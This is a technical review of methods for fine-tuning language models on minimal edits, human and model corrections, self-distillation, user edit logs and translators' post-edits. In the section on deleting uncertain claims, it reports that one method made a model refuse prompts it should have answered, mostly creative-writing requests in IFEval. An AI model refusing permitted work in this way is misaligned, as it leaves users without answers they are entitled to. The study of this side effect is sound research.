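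With the proper selection, a 2-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% of geometry problems in Geometry3K on a single attempt. GRPO alone reached 44.7%, and training on every token with a teacher that saw a description of the diagram reached 48.7%. But the result was sensitive to the weight given to the correction. At each of the four other weights tested, from a tenth to ten times the chosen one, the model scored between 36.6% and 44.2%, below GRPO alone. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better when trained on every token (70.8%) than on the minimal edits (69.9%).

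Other errors have no single location. In InT, the model's corrections led to at least one correct solution for 1,076 of 4,048 problems. For the other three quarters, either the correction was bad or changing one step wasn't enough to fix the solution. Similarly, in work by Zhu and colleagues on failed solutions, always asking for a minimal fix did worse than allowing a new approach when the old one was hopeless.

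An error can also become visible long after its cause. In ReasonIF, a model exceeds a word limit at one particular word, but the cause is that it was wordy from the start. The editing script stops the reasoning at the limit and makes the model answer. Offline training raised compliance with word limits from 0% to 99.9%, but the model may have learned to stop rather than to reason concisely. Yakovleva and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers only with the instructions removed, so it is unknown how stopping early affects the answers.

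Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where answers are easy to check. Scripts can find commas and lower-case letters, and mathematics problems have known answers. For the less mechanical instructions, Yakovleva and colleagues used GPT-5 to find and repair violations. They generated the offline edits only once, so the reported variation between runs leaves out any variation in the editing.

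They also didn't test an obvious alternative, running DPO on the same short edits. The prompt would be the repaired text, the preferred response would be the correction, and the rejected response would be the model's original words. No later text would add stray differences, and the loss would directly penalize the mistake. But unlike cross-entropy, DPO wouldn't penalize other wrong tokens, and experiments by Razin and colleagues showed that it can lower the preferred token's probability even with single-token pairs. The comparisons between SALT and DPO don't settle the matter, because they used whole summaries for DPO.

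When an answer is vague or lacks a caveat, no particular word is wrong, and an editor could insert the missing sentence in several places. FIGA's training data included answers that lacked detail or needed restructuring, and it used the same loss for these as for factual errors. But Guo and colleagues didn't report results by type of fault, so it is unclear whether training on the changed words alone works as well for omissions as for false statements.

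## Who should edit, and what if the editor knows more than the model?

Inserting a missing caveat takes knowledge that the model may not have, so it matters who edits. People can look things up, but their work is slow and expensive. Stronger models can edit thousands of answers cheaply, but they add their own style and mistakes. A model that edits its own answers stays closest to what it would normally write, but it tends to miss the errors it made.

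Editors need to be more reliable as the trained model improves. Suppose an answer makes *n* claims, of which *k* are false. The editor corrects a share *c* of the false claims and spoils a share *e* of the true ones. The edit lowers the number of false claims only if

$$c\,k > e\,(n-k)$$

If 5 of 20 claims are false and the editor corrects 80% of them, the editor can introduce errors into up to 27% of the true claims before doing net harm. If only 1 of the 20 is false, the limit is 4%.

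### Human editors

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of people find faults in answers and a separate group fix them. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and regions. Three to five annotators wrote a review of 50 to 250 words for each answer, and could check facts online but not use language models. The researchers gave the editors the three reviews that agreed most, because outliers tended to be wrong. They left out answers that most reviewers found perfect and answers rated unhelpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite. Each edit therefore involved four to six people, and the final set covers 14,461 answers.

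Even so, many early edits were bad. Editors often ignored the reviews and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers examined samples of these disagreements, the reviewers were right much more often, probably because a serious fault means more work for the editor but not for the reviewer. In one case, reviewers of an answer about destination weddings objected only to generic material, such as a point about "unique experiences". A good edit removed that point, while a bad one also deleted a point about the local economy and added passages on vendor prices and legal paperwork.

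The researchers had such edits redone and kept both versions as preference pairs. Because a person has edited both answers in each pair, signs of editing don't reveal which one is preferred, whereas they do when the rejected answer is the unedited original. Length might still reveal it, because bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average and good ones lengthened them by 33.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the data to train two models, one that reviews an answer and one that edits it before the user sees it. After SFT alone, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the reviews pointed out clear faults. The researchers suspect that copying gives a low loss on most tokens because human editors leave most of the text unchanged. The same dilution weakens SFT on whole edited answers. Reinforcement learning stopped the copying, using a reward model that had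 learned to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. AlpacaEval has easier prompts than Arena Hard.

| Who reviews and edits the answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained reviewer and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| Trained reviewer, then the model itself | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
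| The model itself does both | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

The Arena Hard scores have error margins of about 1.5 points, so they hardly separate these arrangements. Stronger evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose score rose from 62.4 to 74.8 even though the reviewer and editor started as copies of that model. The human reviews and edits evidently taught them to do something the original model didn't do unprompted.

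Wang, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the Nemotron model on improved versions of its own answers, which raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4 without any editing at answer time. Their system had revised eight drafts for each prompt and picked the best result, so selection may account for part of the gain. The human editors worked on the output of many other models, so their edits are better suited to training a general editor than to correcting one particular model.

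*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cheaper arrangement. Meta's annotators compared two answers and could then improve the one they chose, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to change. Meta trained a reward model on the resulting rankings, which put the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Of the three pairs in each ranking, only the edited and chosen answers isolate the effect of the edit, because the rejected answer came from a different model and also differs in style and content. Meta published no comparison with and without the edited answers, so it is unclear how much they helped.

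In conversations where the model used tools, Meta's annotators edited one of two candidate messages only if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the edited message. Meta had already trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use, so the annotators had less to fix.

### Stronger models as editors

A stronger model can easily turn a small repair into a rewrite. For example, GPT-4 Turbo made large revisions for CLAIR because it was prompted to make the text clearer and more engaging as well as to correct it. Developers can instead prompt the editor to correct only factual errors. They can also have it return a list of phrases and replacements, which a script then applies, leaving all other text unchanged.

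Preference training also makes the mistakes an editor adds more harmful than the ones the editor misses. A missed mistake appears in both the original and the edited answer, so its contributions to the DPO update mostly cancel, but an added mistake appears only in the preferred, edited answer, so training makes it more likely. Yu, Xu and colleagues give this as a reason to select from a model's own samples, arguing that existing annotation methods add hallucinations to the training data.

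When answers are easy to check, developers can filter out many bad edits. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, a stronger model criticises and rewrites a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers to about 700 arithmetic problems. A rewrite becomes the preferred answer only if its final answer and format are correct. The Qwen model's score on school mathematics rose from 83.1% to 88.3% with one editor and 88.6% with another. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with harder problems, its score fell from 30.0% to 23.3% and 26.7% respectively, a difference of one or two problems. The check doesn't cover the intermediate steps or whether the rewrite stays close to the original.

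### Details the model can't see

A correct edit can still do harm if it relies on something the model can't perceive. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, call this a supervision-perception mismatch. Suppose a strong vision model notices a small computer mouse beside a laptop, but a weaker model can't see it. Training the weaker model to mention the mouse won't help it see one. It can lower its loss only by learning which objects usually appear near laptops, so it may name those objects in new images whether or not they are there.

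To test this, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 image descriptions from different sources. The table shows percentages on AMBER.

| Source of the descriptions | Mentioned objects that were hallucinated | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model | 9.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA itself | 7.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA itself, selected by a search | 4.5 | 15.4 |

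Training on the stronger model's descriptions doubled the share of descriptions with a hallucination but raised the error rate per object by only a fifth. Longer descriptions could explain much of the difference. If errors were independent, these figures would imply about five objects per description before training and ten after. With ten objects, about 55% of descriptions would contain a hallucination even at the original error rate. But length can't explain everything, because the model also did worse on POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about objects. Its score fell further as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions.

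These were complete descriptions, not edits. In the OPA-DPO experiments, the same LLaVA model hallucinated less after SFT on GPT-4V's edits and other preferred answers, even though GPT-4V also sees more than LLaVA does. The results may differ because an edit mostly removes or corrects claims, while a new description adds many details. If so, the main risk comes from what the editor adds.

### Facts the model never learned

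The same problem arises with facts in text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of PaLM 2 on short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was right.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Training that stopped after five to ten passes through the data did little harm, because the model had hardly learned the unknown facts by then. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on other questions. Across the experiments, test accuracy roughly followed

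$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model answered correctly after training, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set of known facts would score about 44%, compared with 36% if half the facts had been unknown.

Training on facts the model only sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. The most useful corrections may therefore be those the model sometimes makes without help.

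Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, question whether guessing explains the damage. They taught a small Qwen model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 10.3 points when the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when the names were random codes. Both sets train the model to answer questions whose answers it can't know, so a habit of guessing should have done equal harm. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

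Their test covers only facts that the model knew before training. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, so both explanations may be partly right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another finding that learning a new fact can make the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced interference by adding a KL term that kept the model's next-token probabilities close to those of a frozen copy from early in training. With this term, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. However, the term doesn't teach the model to recognise what it doesn't know.

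### Correct the fact, delete it or admit uncertainty

Suppose the model never says the Suez Canal opened in 1869, no matter how many times it is asked. An editor could fix the answer in three ways.

| Repair | Edited answer | Habit that training may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. It connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea…" | Giving exact years, known or not |
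| Delete | "The Suez Canal connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea…" | Leaving out uncertain details |
| Admit | "I'm not sure when the Suez Canal opened. It connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea…" | Saying when a fact is uncertain |

The correction is clearly the best answer to this prompt, but it teaches the model only one fact, and the habit affects many prompts that no editor will check. Deleting the year does little good here because the user asked for it, but deletion suits details that nobody asked about.

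The closest evidence on this choice comes from *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 prompts with human-written answers. One method, UNIT-cut, deleted claims to which the model assigned low probability. The paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, asked the model five questions about each claim, repeated each question once, and removed the claim unless the model recalled it consistently. If too little remained, a refusal replaced the whole answer.

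They then asked each trained model to write 500 short biographies. The table's counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published shares. Most of the unsupported claims are probably false.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Improbable claims deleted | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
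| Unrecalled claims deleted, some refusals | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Deletion alone removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Adding refusals removed far more unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones. The biographies that the model still wrote had about ten supported claims each, the same as before, and eight unsupported ones instead of eighteen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, because the two methods also differ in how they determine what the model knows.

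A second experiment kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and varied only the other 1,777 answers. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when it knew all the factual claims in those answers, but only 13 when half of the claims were unknown to it. Teaching the model to state facts it didn't know almost eliminated the effect of the refusals. An editor who admits uncertainty in some answers but adds unknown facts to others may therefore undo much of the benefit.

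Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse prompts it should have answered. On questions about invented concepts, it raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 44% to 66%, but only 71% of the model's refusals were justified, compared with 79% after ordinary SFT. The model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights training examples by how well the model knows them, rather than dividing them sharply into known and unknown. It reports that the model expressed uncertainty better than after ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same accuracy.

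Meta took a similar approach with Llama 3, on the principle that post-training should help a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The model wrote questions about passages from its own pre-training data and answered each one several times. If its answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model wrote a refusal to use as the training target.

An editor could use the same check. If the right answer appears in some of the model's samples, correcting the original response is fairly safe. If it never appears, the editor could replace the wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty when the user asked for it directly, or delete it when it was only a passing detail. The editor would need to repeat the check for each new version of the model, because an admission of uncertainty becomes false once the model has learned the fact.

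None of these experiments used edits of the model's own answers, and Gekhman and colleagues left open whether DPO has the same effect as SFT. In DPO, deletion may also carry a higher risk of likelihood displacement than the other two repairs.

### The model as its own editor

A model that edits its own answers without outside help can't add facts it never learned. In *Constitutional AI*, the best-known example, a helpful chat model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and revised each answer using one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and repeated this up to four times with newly drawn principles. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. A separate scoring model rated the answers less harmful after each revision, but also less helpful. Writing a criticism first helped small models more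 than large ones, which did nearly as well when asked only to revise.

This works because a model can often recognise a harmful answer it has just written. It can also recognise some of its hallucinations. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had hallucinated was in the image. Removing the objects it now said were absent cut the share of faulty descriptions from 49% to 36%. But the researchers asked only about absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly.

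Checking its own work helps a model only if it can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose training keeps each sampled answer *y* with probability *a*(*y*). The model then learns from the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,a(y')}$$

If 20% of a model's answers are right, and its check passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 43% of the answers it trains on will be right. If the check passes right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 20%. Answers the model never produces can't appear in the training data.

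Several results fit this account. Fine-tuning LLaVA on its own unselected descriptions barely changed its hallucination rate. Becker and colleagues found that using a base model's own unchecked answers as targets was no better than ordinary SFT. At Meta, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the code, showed the model the error messages and let it revise. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but right after revision, so the model could fix much of its own code once it had outside evidence.

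Chen and colleagues also combined the two sources of information. They searched for good descriptions using LLaVA's own check of each sentence, a comparison of the whole description with the dataset's object labels, or both. The share of faulty descriptions fell from 49.0% to 45.6% with the check alone, to 44.0% with the comparison alone (which also included a quality score), and to 32.0% with both.

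### Self-distillation with outside help

A model can also edit with outside help while keeping its own style. In self-distillation, the developer adds feedback or a reference answer *c* to the prompt and has the model answer again. The same model then learns to give that answer without *c*. In 2024, for example, Yang, Pang and colleagues had a model rewrite reference answers in its own words before fine-tuning on the rewrites. (The same term also covers methods such as the KL term that Kaplan and colleagues use, where the frozen copy gets no extra information.)

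To see why the targets stay close to the model's own distribution, suppose its probabilities were perfectly consistent. Bayes' rule would then give

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(c \mid x, y)$$

The extra information raises the probability of answers that fit it and lowers the rest. Among answers that fit equally well, the model still favors the wording it would normally use. Real models behave this way only roughly, but this helps explain why Qwen's corrections for InT, written with a reference solution in the prompt, were more probable under the model than the reference solutions themselves.

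A newer version doesn't need a finished rewrite. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Shenfeld and colleagues called SDFT, in which the model answers without help and a copy of it with a demonstration in its prompt supplies the training signal. The loss for each answer adds up a KL divergence over its tokens:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

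Suppose the unaided model gives the opening year as "1859" with probability 60%, "1869" with 20% and other years with 20%. With a hint in its prompt, the copy gives them 3%, 95% and 2%. The divergence at that token is 1.9 nats. The hint changes little at most other tokens, so the divergence there is close to zero. The loss is therefore concentrated on the wrong year, even though nobody marked it as an error.

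Even in self-distillation, where the editor is a copy of the model that sees a reference answer, the editor can know more than the model, because the answer may contain facts the model doesn't know. The copy then states those facts confidently, and the model learns to sound equally confident without the information that justified it. Giving an image model's copy a list of objects too small for it to see would cause the same mismatch as using a stronger editor. The method also fails when the copy can't use the help. If it doesn't understand the correct proof it is given, it can't identify which of its own steps to change.

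### A stronger model's signal without an edit

On-policy distillation replaces the prompted copy with a stronger model. The trained model writes an answer, and the stronger one assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2023) describes the approach. The loss is the same sum, without *c* in the teacher's prompt. If the trained model writes "1859" with a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the log-probabilities differ by 4.1 nats at that token. A single reward for the whole answer wouldn't show where the fault was.

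Because the trained model writes all the text, it learns in the situations it actually reaches, as in DAgger. The method also takes little compute, because the teacher can score a finished answer in one pass instead of generating a new one token by token. But developers need the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and comparing them with the trained model's is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

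The teacher also has to score text that follows a mistake. Once the answer contains "1859", a false remark about the canal's early traffic may be the most natural continuation, and the teacher may give it a high probability. An editor would correct the year first and let the model continue from there. The teacher's knowledge poses the same risk as an editor's. The teacher will favour "1869" whether or not the trained model has learned the date, and it will favour an admission of uncertainty only when it is uncertain itself. The minimally editing teacher in *Edit, Don't Imitate* gives a narrower signal, but it also receives a correct solution, so it can still favour facts the trained model hasn't learned.

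## How much do people's edits reveal about what they want?

Unlike any teacher model, users know what they need the text for. When a writing assistant drafts an email, the user fixes the draft and sends it, and the software can keep both versions. Developers get such edits free and in large numbers. But users fix only what they notice and care about, whereas paid annotators follow instructions about what to fix.

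### Three signals in one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues analyse logs of user edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Each record holds a request *x*, the model's draft *y* and the version *y*′ that the user kept. The kept version can be an SFT target or form a preference pair with the draft. The amount of changed text is a third signal, and developers can use reinforcement learning to try to reduce it.

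When an expert leaves a draft unchanged, SFT uses it as another target, and the cost measure rates it as perfect. DPO learns nothing from it, because the two responses are identical and the gap between them is always zero.

The size of an edit is also a crude measure of how bad a fault is. Correcting the year in the thirty-token Suez answer changes one token, or 3% of the text. Turning the answer into bullet points might change half of it, which would make the wrong layout count as 15 times as serious as the wrong year.

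### When does an edit count as a preference?

The Bradley-Terry assumption behind DPO normally describes how a judge chooses between two sampled responses. With edits, the model writes only one response and the user revises it to produce the other, so it isn't obvious that the assumption still holds. Misra and colleagues show that it does for a certain kind of user.

Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the amount of editing that users do to draft *y* on average. If less editing is better, the best policy is the one from the earlier formula, with −*c* as the reward:

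$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user turns *y* into *y*′. The central assumption is the *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the best policy gives the answer with 1869 a probability of 0.8 and the answer with 1859 a probability of 0.1. Users must then be eight times as likely to change 1859 to 1869 as to change 1869 to 1859. For example, they might make the first change in 40% of the drafts with 1859 and the second in 5% of the drafts with 1869.

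A pair containing both answers can arise in two ways. The model can write *y* and the user turn it into *y*′, or the model can write *y*′ and the user turn it into *y*. The probability that *y*′ is the edited version is the first route's share of the total:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}$$

(The prompt *x* is left out to save space.) By the balance equation, $\pi^*(y')$ and $\pi^*(y)$ can replace the two *q* terms, because only their ratio matters. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator then gives

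$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}} = \sigma\big(\Delta^*(y') - \Delta^*(y)\big) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is a Bradley-Terry preference with reward −*c*/β. In the Suez example, the model writes 1859 with probability 0.6 and 1869 with probability 0.2. The first route has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so 1869 is the edited version in 96% of these pairs.

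The result supports DPO, but with a different constant. The DPO loss multiplies the difference Δ\*(*y*′) − Δ\*(*y*) by β, whereas the result has no factor in front of it. At β = 0.1, a model that fitted the pairs perfectly would change the log-probabilities ten times as much as the best policy does. The mismatch isn't visible in the published derivation because its last line drops the division by β.

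### What the assumption asks of users

Users can miss faults and even spoil good drafts and still satisfy the balance equation, as long as each edit and its reverse occur in the right proportion. But a perfectly consistent user does not satisfy it. If someone always corrects 1859 and never makes the opposite change, the equation would require the best policy to give 1859 zero probability, and the formula for π\* never does that. DPO would still favor the correction, but no finite gap would fit the data, so the gap would keep growing until training ended.

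The model's own habits cause a more serious problem, because π\* contains π_ref. Suppose users like "opened" and "was inaugurated" equally well, but the model writes "opened" ten times as often. The balance equation then holds only if users replace "was inaugurated" with "opened" ten times as often as the reverse. But users don't know the model's probabilities.

If users instead replace each wording with the other at the same rate, ten in eleven pairs will change "opened" to "was inaugurated", because ten times as many drafts start with "opened". A perfect fit to these pairs at β = 0.1 would make "was inaugurated" a billion times as likely as "opened", even though no user cared which one the model used.

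Misra and colleagues construct an example to show that a user can satisfy the equation. The user in their example ignores the draft, so isn't really editing, and writes the ideal text with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a text at random.

### What one round of edits can teach

To bound the error of SFT, the theory needs a second assumption, that the user turns any draft into the ideal answer with at least some probability γ. The ideal answer is the single most likely text under π\*.

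Measure the distance between two policies by the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If γ is 0.3, then at least 30% of edits end in the same text, no matter where they began. Only the other 70% can depend on the draft. Editing also leaves π\* itself unchanged, because the balance equation makes the traffic between any two texts equal in both directions. Together these facts give the contraction result:

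$$\| q \circ \pi - \pi^* \| \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\, \| \pi - \pi^* \|$$

where *q* ∘ π is the distribution of texts after users have edited the output of π. If the model starts at a distance of 0.8, the edited texts are at most 0.56 away. SFT imitates the edited texts, so even with unlimited data the guarantee stops at 0.56.

Developers could release the retrained model, collect new edits and repeat. After six rounds the bound would be 0.09, but in the analysis each round needs about twice as many edits as the one before. Misra and colleagues didn't test this procedure.

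A γ of 0.3 is plausible when the answer is a date. For a 200-word email, hardly any user will arrive at one particular text, so γ is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. SFT may still do well, since the bound only limits how badly it can do.

The bound for DPO doesn't contain γ, so with enough pairs the error can become as small as desired, even if users only ever improve drafts a little. The number of pairs needed depends on coverage, meaning how well the logged pairs represent the comparisons that matter for the policies under consideration. If all the drafts are in prose, the log contains little evidence of how users would react to a table. The number of pairs needed also rises steeply with how far training may move the model. Raising the largest permitted gap between two responses from 1 to 5 units of reward multiplies that number by nearly 900.

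Reinforcement learning on the cost needs the fewest edits when the cost is easy to predict from the text, such as when it is a weighted sum of a few features. The experiments leave out the version in the analysis because it was too hard to implement.

### Tests with simulated users

The experiments use two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Llama 3.1 8B writes the drafts. Qwen3 32B simulates a user whose hidden preferences depend on the kind of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief".

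In the training data, a thorough user edits each draft to satisfy every preference on the list, while a partial user edits to satisfy a few chosen at random each time. Each user provided 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Both would be content with the same final text, but the partial user approaches it in small steps. Every test run used the thorough user and 200 drafts.

The table shows the mean edit cost, which is the number of words changed divided by the length of the draft. Lower is better.

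| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on summaries worked when the training edits were complete and did almost nothing when they were partial. DPO's failure with the thorough user is harder to explain, since it left the model worse than it was before training. Likelihood displacement, which the theory doesn't account for, could be responsible.

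Models trained with either DPO loss also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. For all methods, the researchers cut off any output once it began repeating 200 characters, so the scores in the table are for outputs after this fix.

The SFT term helped a lot on summaries, but on emails with partial edits it removed all of DPO's gain. In the last row, the system instead keeps all three trained models and learns from the edit costs which one to use. This was never the best option, but it was never far behind. The pattern was similar when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the test user, except that the SFT term also gave the lowest edit cost on emails with thorough edits.

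These results are little help in understanding minimal edits. An untrained model's summary needed changes amounting to 95% of its length, so the simulated user nearly rewrote it. That user's preferences also concern style and format, and it never overlooks anything on its list. Misra and colleagues name coding assistants, which leave similar logs, as an application, but their experiments don't include code. A programmer may also change the code later because of a new requirement, in which case the draft had no fault to learn from.

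### Writing the preference down

Gao and colleagues use edits without training the model. Their framework, PRELUDE, has a language model infer a written description of what the user wants and put it in the prompt for later drafts. Fine-tuning a separate model for each user would be expensive, and it could undo behaviour that developers had checked in safety tests. Users can also read and correct the description.

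Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. For a new document, it finds the most similar past documents (one or five, depending on the version) and the preference inferred for each.
2. If there are several, the language model merges them into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the user changed little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

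Without the exception for small edits, an untouched draft would look like evidence that the user has no preferences, when in fact the draft had satisfied them.

GPT-4 acted as both the writer and the user in the main tests. Over 200 summaries, the total number of tokens edited fell from about 48,300 without learning to 33,000 with the best version of CIPHER. Over 200 emails, it fell from 31,100 to 8,400. When the writer was given the true preferences, the totals were about 6,600 for summaries and 1,900 for emails.

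Showing the writer past edits without a description reduced the editing of summaries to 38,600 tokens but didn't reliably help with emails. Inferring one description for all documents made summaries worse than learning nothing did, because emojis preferred in one kind of summary are a nuisance in another.

CIPHER often got the user's preference wrong, though a description that is only partly right can still save editing work. In the version that needed the least editing on summaries, the inferred description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For Reddit posts, the user wanted a second-person narrative, but an early description mentioned only "concise and coherent storytelling".

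In a small test, three people edited a mixed set of summaries from CIPHER and from the writer that knew the preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the other writer's. But the researchers had told the participants which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show whether a model can infer people's own preferences from their edits.

### Translators' corrections

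Professional translators provide much better evidence about real edits. They routinely correct machine translations before publication, which is called post-editing. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that people are unreliable when asked which of two translations is better, since one may be more fluent and the other more faithful. A post-editor doesn't face this choice, because the task is to improve the draft.

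Berger and colleagues trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on 7,000 corrected translations from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian. The editors had changed nearly all the German drafts but left 57% of the Russian ones alone. For preference training, they chose IPO because the edited version is always preferred to the draft. With such pairs, IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two versions, while DPO keeps widening the gap without limit.

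The table shows translation quality, scored by the automatic metric XCOMET-XXL, and how often the trained model gave the correction a higher average log-probability per token than the draft. The second measure covers only drafts that the editors changed.

| Training | Quality, German | Quality, Russian | Correction more likely, German | Correction more likely, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
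| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 97.6 | 94.8 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

SFT on the corrections also made the faulty drafts more likely, though the drafts weren't in its training data. The two versions share so much text that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. In Russian, the probability of the drafts rose more than that of the corrections. IPO alone widened the gap between corrections and drafts but lowered the probability of both in German. Only methods that combined both kinds of training made the corrections much more likely than the drafts.

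This experiment tests SFT alone, preference training (IPO) alone, both, and neither, which makes it possible to check whether SFT makes preference training work better. Using both gave the best scores, but in German IPO added only 0.5 points after SFT, compared with 2.4 without SFT. The smaller gain is hard to interpret because scores near the top of the scale have little room to improve. In Russian, most of the gain from SFT came from teaching the model the task, because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text.

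The drafts in this study came from other translation systems, and the same is usually true in industry, where companies replace models faster than they can collect corrections. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the old draft shapes the result. It compared 24,220 Hindi corrections made at Amazon with both the drafts the translators had started from and translations by a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. The corrections were closer to the old draft 55% of the time and closer to the new translation 24% of the time. If the translators had worked from scratch, the two shares should have been similar.

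Training the newer model on these corrections barely helped, even though the researchers had selected ones that modernised the style, a known weakness of the model. The share of translations that passed all seven quality checks rose by 1.8 points with SFT and fell by 0.4 with DPO. The corrections were better than the new model's output in style but worse in most other ways, so imitating them as a whole offered little benefit.

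StalePO instead builds on APO-down, which lowers the probability of both the correction and the old draft. StalePO also penalises any fall in the probability of the model's own translation and limits how much each next-token distribution changes. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a rise of 13.8 points. But accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the automatic checks, mostly because the model simplified too much. For Turkish, without any selection of corrections, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points.

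The same study shows why closeness to people's edits can be a misleading test. SFT scored highest on BLEU, which counts phrases shared with the corrected text, and StalePO scored lower than no training. The amount of editing in user logs has a similar weakness as a measure when users tend to keep whatever is in the draft.

### Edits that rely on what the user knows

A doctor who corrects an AI-drafted note may add a test result that came in later or a remark from an unrecorded conversation. Such an edit reflects the doctor's knowledge as much as their preferences. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 clinician-edited notes and estimated that more than 45% contained at least one edit with no support in the model's input.

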